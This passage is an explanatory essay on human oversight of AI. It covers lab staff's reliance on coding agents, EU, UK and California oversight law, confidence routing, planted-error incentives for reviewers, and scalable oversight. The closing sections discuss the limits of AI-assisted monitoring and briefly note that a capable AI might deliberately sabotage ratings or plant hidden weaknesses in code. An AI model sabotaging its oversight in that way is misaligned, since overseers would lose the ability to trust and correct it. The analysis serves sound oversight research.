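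Even excellent tests wouldn't teach engineers how their software works. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of the 21 users worried about losing their understanding of the code. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed still read every line of serious projects, because coworkers relied on the developer's knowledge of the code when deciding how to connect it to other systems.

### AI-led research inside the laboratories

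AI companies now use agents to help build their next models. Most of what outsiders know about how staff supervise this work comes from the companies and their employees. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also says that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the results. Bodkin and colleagues, who want the companies to test their staff's understanding, point out that a person could do all three without understanding the work.

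Some employees at AI companies say they are losing track of the work they do with coding agents. One at Anthropic described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code and that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work that models drive. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read the first one's output. According to roon, people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says Anthropic has reached a stage of AI adoption in which people intervene in agents' work only in exceptional cases.

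These admissions are striking, but there are too few to show how common the practice is. Engineers who still read every line have less reason to post about it. OpenAI publishes figures on how often its staff had to intervene in agents' tasks, and Anthropic reports on its ability to oversee agents and intervene in their work. Neither company measures whether staff understand the results. An intervention could mean that an engineer read the code and found a flaw, or only that someone saw the program crash and told the agent to try again.

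## What the law requires of human oversight

Laws in Europe and the United States now require human oversight of some AI systems, mainly those that affect people's jobs, credit, medical care or liberty. These laws specify what overseers must be able to do and what authority they must have, but rarely require evidence that they catch errors. Someone with full power to override a system can still approve its every decision without reading it.

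### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work. Both have duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or help judges.

Article 14 mostly regulates how high-risk systems are designed. Providers must build them so that overseers can understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, notice when it malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system with a button or a similar procedure. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers have some room to decide how much an overseer needs.

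The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work.

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. They must generally tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

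These requirements come close to meaningful human oversight, but they don't explicitly include time to review each case, though "support" might include it. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. It is unclear whether a bank would break the law if it trained its reviewers well and gave them the power to override the system, but allowed them only ten seconds per case.

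Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses too much on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen but can't control the caseload, which the deployer sets. Laux and Ruschemeier also question how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias. Even awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their training.

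Article 14 also includes a warning about relying on a system too much, but none about relying on it too little, which was the more common mistake among Penda's clinical officers. An overseer who understands a system's abilities should make that mistake less often. But the Act doesn't require the deployer to check whether the overseer's overrides do more good than harm.

### A later start, and little guidance so far

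Companies were due to comply with most of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

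According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside them for years. Systems for public authorities, however, must eventually comply even if their design does not change.

The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the others as still in development.

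Official guidance on oversight is also missing. The European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, cover only which systems count as high-risk, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The Commission planned to publish guidelines on the high-risk requirements and deployers' duties during 2026, but doesn't seem to have done so yet.

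Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider couldn't take a system out of the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve its output. The provider could claim an exemption if, for example, the system only did a narrow procedural task or improved work a person had already finished, but not if the system profiled people.

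### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies can still automate such decisions if the person consents or a contract makes it necessary, but the person can then demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Legislation can also authorise them if it includes suitable safeguards.

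Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing when they significantly affect people. European data protection authorities have advised that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, such as having an employee approve each result without any real influence over it. The EU's Court of Justice also considered Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

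A bank refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. According to the National Law Review, it also argued that it had made no decision, because the bank had independently refused the loan.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The Court reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, companies could get around Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another announce the result. The bank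 might also be unable to explain a score it hadn't produced, so the applicant needed rights against the agency.

The judgment doesn't specify how much reliance is too much. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may have approved the refusals without reading the applications, or they may have checked all 100 and found good reason to make an exception for two. The Court focused on how much the score determines the outcome, so it is unclear how much careful checking would matter. Courts might extend the reasoning to tools such as the Polish job-centre profiles, which clerks hardly ever changed.

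### The UK's test and California's rule for insurers

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already explained in its guidance on AI what makes human involvement meaningful. Reviewers must weigh the system's recommendation alongside other relevant factors and have the authority and competence to reject it. Someone who routinely applies the output doesn't meet that standard.

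The Act allows most solely automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records, so an organisation that fails the test hasn't necessarily broken the law. It must tell people about the decision and let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It therefore has less reason to add a token human review than it would if such decisions were banned. But these safeguards don't cover someone whose case had meaningful human involvement, even if the reviewer relied heavily on a faulty score.

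California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, is more specific about what a reviewer must do. Health insurers can't let an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues can do that. The reviewer must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers reviews after treatment as well as before, so an insurer would find it hard to defend the batches of unread denials that former Cigna doctors described.

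SB 1120 also bars tools from basing their conclusions only on data about groups of patients. Relying on such data is a common complaint about predictions like nH Predict's. The patients suing over nH Predict probably couldn't use SB 1120, though, because their Medicare Advantage plans fall mainly under federal law.

Insurers in California can still use AI to approve care automatically. This makes sense if wrongly refusing treatment usually does more harm than paying for an unnecessary test. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, and a patient who gets a denial letter can't tell whether the doctor spent ten minutes reading her file or signed the denial in a second. Regulators would have to ask for the insurer's time records to find out.

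### Green's objection

All these rules assume that a competent person with enough authority can catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that the evidence contradicts this assumption. Green (2022) argues that the policies therefore do harm as well as failing to help. He says they provide "a false sense of security", which lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm it couldn't otherwise justify, because a person will supposedly correct it. When the algorithm hurts someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was meant to stop it.

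Human oversight didn't prevent discrimination in an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Decisions were less biased by gender with the fair AI, though participants' own biases still affected their decisions. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and said they needed guidance on when to override the AI.

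Even a reviewer who cares about fairness may be unable to see discrimination in individual cases. Suppose an AI recommends 60% of men and 50% of equally qualified women. A recruiter who sees ten of each would see, on average, six men and five women recommended, a difference that could easily be chance. An auditor who sees 1,000 of each would see about 600 and 500, which is very unlikely to be chance. The auditor needs only the AI's recommendations and the applicants' qualifications, and could do this check before anyone used the system.

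Allegheny County's call workers and the best of the mid-Atlantic bail judges showed some skill at overseeing algorithms, so the claim that people can't do it is too broad. The evidence better supports a narrower version of Green's argument, that legislators shouldn't assume people can oversee an algorithm until the people, the system and the task have been tested together.

Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that human oversight is only one of its safeguards. Providers of high-risk systems must meet separate requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 presents oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain. A provider therefore can't make up for an inaccurate system by having someone watch it. How much this helps will depend on the unfinished standards and on how strictly regulators enforce them.

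Another reply is that oversight can involve more than checking individual outputs. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also count as overseers developers who look for patterns across many cases and compliance officers who can demand that a company retrain its model. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, an agency would need evidence of results as well as a list of qualified reviewers. Like Green, they worry about giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

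Green would still let people take part in decisions, but an agency would first have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it plans. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under this rule, Poland would have needed evidence that job-centre clerks could recognise a wrong profile before relying on them to correct one.

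Green's proposal would delay useful tools, because an agency can't get good evidence about its own staff without a trial. The risk tool that reduced children's injuries in Grimon and Mills's trial might have spent years waiting for approval. The evidence can also go out of date, because staff may check less carefully after an update makes the system more accurate. Green wrote about governments, and a private insurer has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval, although a regulator could demand the same evidence before letting the insurer use a system.

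### Reasons for a human decision other than accuracy

People may have good reasons to want a human decision even if it is no more accurate than the algorithm's. One is that somebody should be answerable for it. A judge can explain why she detained a defendant, a higher court can reverse her, and in some places voters can remove her. Someone can also be answerable without deciding each case. For example, the head of an agency could take public responsibility for its algorithm. But someone responsible for 100,000 automated decisions can usually explain only the policy, which won't satisfy a person who wants to know why her own claim failed.

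People also need a chance to contest a decision. If a lender's file confuses an applicant with someone of the same name, she needs to reach a person who will listen and can correct it. Reviewing only contested decisions takes much less staff time than reviewing all of them, so staff can spend longer on each. If 5% of people objected, an office with ten seconds of staff time per case could spend more than three minutes on each contested one. The office would miss mistakes affecting people too ill, busy or discouraged to object, so it should also check some uncontested cases.

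Respect for the person is harder to define. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued that in a democracy, people who judge others should be subject to judgment themselves. Unlike an algorithm, a judge could one day be a defendant, and she knows what it would mean to lose her freedom. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubted that such concerns justify a general right to a human decision and suggested that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might often be better.

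The weight that respect deserves depends on the decision. A criminal sentence expresses blame and sometimes mercy, so it matters who passes it. A sepsis alert is a prediction about an infection, and few patients would accept later treatment so that a person, rather than an algorithm, could detect it. Even in court, a defendant wrongly jailed by a judge may not feel more respected than one correctly released by an algorithm.

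### Who takes the blame

Nominal sign-off provides someone to blame but doesn't ensure that anyone can answer for the decision. A doctor who never opened the file, for example, can't explain why the patient's claim was denied. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied the nurses at Duke, calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

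A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how this can happen. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. Uber had earlier cut the staff in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

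Vasquez did neglect her job, so the blame was at least partly fair. But punishing her did little to change an arrangement in which one person had to stay alert for hours beside a system that rarely required intervention. A reviewer with ten seconds per case has a stronger excuse, because that is too little time to do the job properly.

Nominal sign-off can also make decisions harder to contest. A company that records a human approval may claim that the decision wasn't solely automated and refuse the human review that the law would otherwise guarantee. The person affected would then have to prove that the approval was nominal, usually without access to the records that could show it.

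Approving a decision without reading the patient's case also hardly seems respectful. The patient is denied a proper review, and a letter implying that a doctor considered her case misleads her. If the company admitted that software had made the decision, she would at least know that no one had yet considered her circumstances and that it might be worth asking someone to.

A signature can still provide useful evidence. Cigna recorded denials by doctor, so reporters could show that one medical director had signed far more denials than she could have read. Logging those claims as denied by software would have provided the same evidence without involving her.

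## Oversight arrangements for AI that exceeds expert accuracy

An organisation can follow every rule on human oversight and still make worse decisions, because staff who are free to override a very accurate AI may introduce more errors than they correct. Banning overrides would prevent this, but it would also stop staff from correcting serious mistakes. The organisation could instead allow overrides only where they are likely to help, give staff a reason to examine those cases closely, and check the results.

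### Routing cases by confidence

Routing by confidence lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about and leaves the rest to a person. Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. It marks 100 cases as uncertain and gets 30 of them wrong, so the other 20 errors are among the 900 confident cases. Suppose also that an expert overrides half of the errors she sees and a tenth of the correct outputs.

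| Cases the expert can override | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| All 1,000 | 25 | 95 | 88% |
| Only the 100 uncertain ones | 15 | 7 | 95.8% |

The expert is five times as likely to override an error as a correct output. Her overrides therefore produce more corrections than needless changes in the uncertain cases, where correct outputs outnumber errors by 2.3 to 1, but not in the confident cases, where the ratio is 44 to 1. Letting her override only the uncertain cases avoids 88 needless changes and loses 10 corrections.

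Under this arrangement, nobody sees the 20 confident errors. The organisation therefore still needs to audit a random sample of confident cases, using a method more reliable than the expert's usual review. If she reviewed 90 confident cases, she would object to about 10, and the AI would be right in nearly all of those. If the error rate among confident cases then rose from 2% to 10%, she would object to about 13, and her manager probably wouldn't notice the difference. Having several experts review the sample independently, or comparing the AI's answers with what later happened, would show much more clearly that errors in the sample had risen from two to nine.

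Routing also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) paired 23 expert players with 16 AI agents in a question-answering game. The teams did better than the people or the AI alone. But the AI's stated confidence was least useful when a player and an AI disagreed and the player had to decide whom to trust. In those cases, it was little better than chance at indicating whether the AI was right.

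People may also have less to add as AI improves. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which used GPT-4o, sending uncertain statements to people was significantly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The economists estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. It would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before. They didn't test this with people, but assumed that someone who sees a given probability from the AI does equally well whichever model produced it. Their participants were lay people, and a professional with private information might add more.

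Some organisations can't let the AI decide any cases alone, perhaps because the law requires a human decision. In the same experiment, people who had to decide every case did significantly better when they saw the AI's estimates. A three-level signal worked about as well as the exact probability.

### What to show the person who decides

When a case goes to a person, the organisation has to choose how much of the AI's work to show them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, October 2025) tested this choice together with routing. Raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users was factually accurate, and the researchers compared their judgements with those of more reliable raters.

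An AI rater split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and reached a verdict. It made 50 attempts at each sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common verdict. The human raters were online workers whom the researchers hadn't selected for skill in fact-checking. Several of them rated each sentence, and the majority view counted as the human answer.

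| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The people rated the 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. They were right on 71.3% of them and the AI on 60.5%, a difference of about 30 sentences. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

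Separate groups of raters then received different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Individual raters were significantly more accurate than raters without help only when they saw the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

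Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help. An AI's verdict on a low-confidence case is often wrong, but the web pages it found may still help someone who reads them with an open mind.

The benefit of showing evidence may not last. Many of the raters behind the 91.3% figure had taken part before, so some of the improvement probably came from practice. In a later round, the accuracy of individual raters working without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made them significantly more accurate, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate on the uncertain sentences. A professional who is already good at a task might respond like these practised raters, but the study didn't test that.

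*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study also led by Rishub Jain, found much less benefit from routing. It tested routing on eight sets of questions, ranging from reading comprehension to spotting deception. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer among lay raters was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing method reached 69.3%, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance. Perfect routing could have added at most 8.9 points, because the people were right and the AI wrong in only 8.9% of cases.

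### Keeping reviewers attentive

Reviewers who see only the cases where the AI is uncertain often find mistakes, which gives them a reason to keep looking. Those who audit cases where the AI is confident rarely find any. Their employer could give them a similar reason to keep looking by replacing some of the AI's correct outputs with wrong ones and paying a bonus for each one they catch.

Yin and colleagues developed this idea in response to the contracting paradox, the rising cost of paying people to check an accurate AI. They show that random spot checks don't solve the problem, since someone who approves everything will still pass nearly all of them. With planted errors, a reviewer who doesn't mind risk chooses the level of effort e at which

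ρ · b · q′(e) = c′(e).

The share of cases with planted errors is ρ, and the bonus for catching one is b. The left side is the reviewer's expected gain from a little more effort, where q′(e) is how much that effort raises her chance of catching an error. The right side is what that effort costs her. The AI's error rate is on neither side, so her incentive to check stays the same however accurate the AI becomes.

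Suppose a check takes $5 worth of a reviewer's time and always finds an error if there is one. If the employer plants errors in 5% of cases and pays $100 for each one caught, a check earns her $5 on average, just enough to cover her time. If the employer instead paid for correct final answers, and the AI was wrong once in 100 cases, it would have to pay $500 for each correct answer to make checking worthwhile.

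The scheme can also keep people checking when real errors are too rare or minor to make checking worth their time. The planted errors must resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past AI mistakes that people corrected. This makes the test realistic but may train reviewers to look for old kinds of mistakes.

The evidence for the scheme comes from proofs and from simulated reviewers who respond to pay as the theory assumes. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands planted errors in the work of professional testers, but it did so to measure their attention rather than to improve it.

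*When Thinking Pays Off* tested a different incentive on 180 online workers, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's advice. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus another 3p if they chose to work out the answer themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for working out the answer themselves on images where the AI had low confidence.

| Bonus for working out the answer | Accuracy | Accepted the AI's answer directly |
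|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 51% |
| On every image | 63.2% | 13% |
| Only when the AI had low confidence | 65.3% | 20% |

The bonuses clearly changed how people worked, but a difference of one percentage point between groups of 60 is weak evidence that they changed accuracy. Some people also gamed the bonus by choosing to work out the answer themselves and then submitting the AI's, so an employer that rewards independent effort may get only the appearance of it. The more targeted bonus fits well with routing because it pays for effort where the AI is likely to need correcting, but people who received it also reported a higher mental load and finished fewer images.

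In research that Jain and colleagues cite, people overrelied on AI less when they were asked for their own judgment before seeing the AI's. But asking first can also make people stubborn. In the question-answering game, players who began with a wrong answer were especially likely to pass up correct advice if an AI suggestion agreed with their answer.

The organisation can get around that by letting a formula combine the two judgments. In the chest X-ray experiment, such a formula beat both the AI alone and the radiologists who saw the AI's estimates. This might work less well once people know about the formula because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, they might exaggerate their estimates to get more influence.

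Employers could require reasons for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing, so that approving a case without reading it is no longer the quickest choice. If a reason takes ten minutes to write, a clerk who sees 30 people a day would need five hours to give one for each. Asking for reasons in three random cases a day would take half an hour. Professionals can satisfy such a rule with a stock phrase, as Kentucky judges could with "flight risk", so asking for a specific fact from the file would help.

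Feedback has been tested more directly on professionals. Treatment errors fell at Penda's clinics after managers began coaching officers, but the coaching dealt mainly with officers who ignored good advice. The result doesn't show that feedback would keep officers looking for mistakes when the signal is green.

### Overseeing the system as well as the case

Even attentive reviewers may find case-by-case checking a poor use of their expertise. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's typical mistakes or making sure that borderline answers were graded fairly. Some preferred to check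 tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is unlikely to uncover the worst errors.

Experts can also oversee the system as a whole. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist checks individual scans, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the AI's accuracy. The last two can notice patterns that aren't visible in any single scan, but they need the authority to act on what they find.

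Much of this work can begin before launch. The hospital should validate the model on its own patients, since the same Epic model can perform quite differently at two hospitals in one group. If the hospital plans to use routing, it should also check whether the model's errors occur mostly in low-confidence cases. A model could be as accurate overall as advertised but make most of its local mistakes with high confidence, and routing would then send people the wrong cases.

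A hospital can run a silent trial, in which staff don't see the model's output, to find the patients only the model would have caught. After the trial, it can show staff some of the outputs and ask which they would have overridden. Because it already knows what happened to those patients, it can estimate how well staff distinguish errors from correct outputs before their overrides affect anyone. These comparisons become harder after launch because an alert can lead to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome.

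After launch, the hospital can compare logged overrides with outcomes and give more discretion to people whose overrides prove good. Some mid-Atlantic bail judges beat the algorithm, so banning all overrides would have wasted their skill. But identifying such people takes a lot of data. If a doctor's overrides are right 60% of the time, the hospital needs about 200 of them to be reasonably sure of distinguishing her from someone who is right half the time. At two overrides a week, that takes nearly two years, and an update to the model could make the results obsolete before then.

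A hospital can evaluate kinds of override much faster than it can evaluate individual doctors. If 50 doctors each make two overrides a week, the hospital has 200 to study after two weeks. It might find that overrides for dialysis patients are usually right and that those based on a general impression are usually wrong. It could then allow the first kind freely and require a second opinion for the second. This depends on doctors recording their real reasons, so the hospital shouldn't punish them for overrides that turn out badly.

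Someone also needs the authority to switch the model off, and should know in advance what would justify doing so. A sudden jump in overrides would be one reason. A slow decline in accuracy may barely change the number of overrides, so the decision should also consider the audits. This person shouldn't be a manager whose targets depend on keeping the model running. Staff must also still be able to do the work without the model, which is harder if they have lost practice.

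### When no expert can judge the output

All of these arrangements require someone to find out whether the AI was right, though sometimes this can happen later. Even if no doctor understands why a model predicts that a patient will develop sepsis, the hospital can wait and see whether she does. The hardest case is an output that experts can't evaluate and whose faults may stay hidden, such as a very long program that might contain a deliberate weakness.

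Researchers have proposed using AI to help people judge such work. This is usually called scalable oversight, though Jain and colleagues call it amplified oversight. It relies on the hope that checking a specific claim is easier than evaluating the whole output. An engineer who couldn't review a million lines of code might still confirm that one line sends a password to the wrong place, if an AI pointed it out.

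AI can help people oversee other AI in several ways. An AI critic can point out flaws to the person, two AIs can argue for different answers while the person decides between them, or an AI can break a question into smaller ones that people can answer. The results so far are mixed. Jain and colleagues cite research in which an AI critic found more faults than individual people did, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. In their own experiments, debate didn't make raters more accurate. They note that they hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides, and that raters may have ignored the long arguments.

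Xu and colleagues tried having an AI break questions into smaller ones. On questions where the AI had been uncertain, people's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points in reading comprehension and fell by 42 in a set of difficult science questions. These figures are rough because each set supplied few questions. Accuracy didn't change on three sets that tested whether people could spot deception. The AI had divided the conversations in these sets by subject, so a conversation about gardening produced smaller questions about gardening. None of the smaller questions was about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

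A more basic objection is that the assistant and the system it checks may make the same errors. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and an assistant catches 90% of the errors it doesn't share. If they share none, the assistant misses about one error. If they share five, it misses those and perhaps one more. A person who relies on the assistant will probably miss them too, and may feel more confident because two AIs agree. The risk is especially obvious when the assistant is a second copy of the same model, as when OpenAI staff ask one copy of Astra to read another's work.

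Using an assistant from a different developer might reduce the overlap, but the two models may have learned from much of the same text. Jain and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable AI might deliberately sabotage the ratings. Showing people evidence instead of a verdict gives some protection, as long as they can understand the evidence and the AI hasn't left out anything important.

People seem to make some different mistakes from AI, which is a reason to keep them involved. In one of the deception tests, people were better at noticing attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. But across the deception tests, the AI's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance, so it couldn't be used to identify the cases that needed a person. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for signs of error in the model's internal activity instead.

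People can also keep control of the goals, even if they can't check how to achieve them. A patient can decide that she would rather avoid severe side effects than live a few months longer, even if only an AI can estimate what each treatment would do. But if its estimates are wrong, she could choose a treatment that causes severe side effects and doesn't extend her life.

Researchers can simulate this situation by giving lay people tasks with known answers on which the AI outperforms them, as Jain's and Xu's teams did. A method that helps lay people catch the AI's mistakes might also help experts supervise an AI that has surpassed them. But researchers can measure how many errors the assistant and the system share only on questions that somebody can answer, and the overlap may be larger on questions that nobody can answer.
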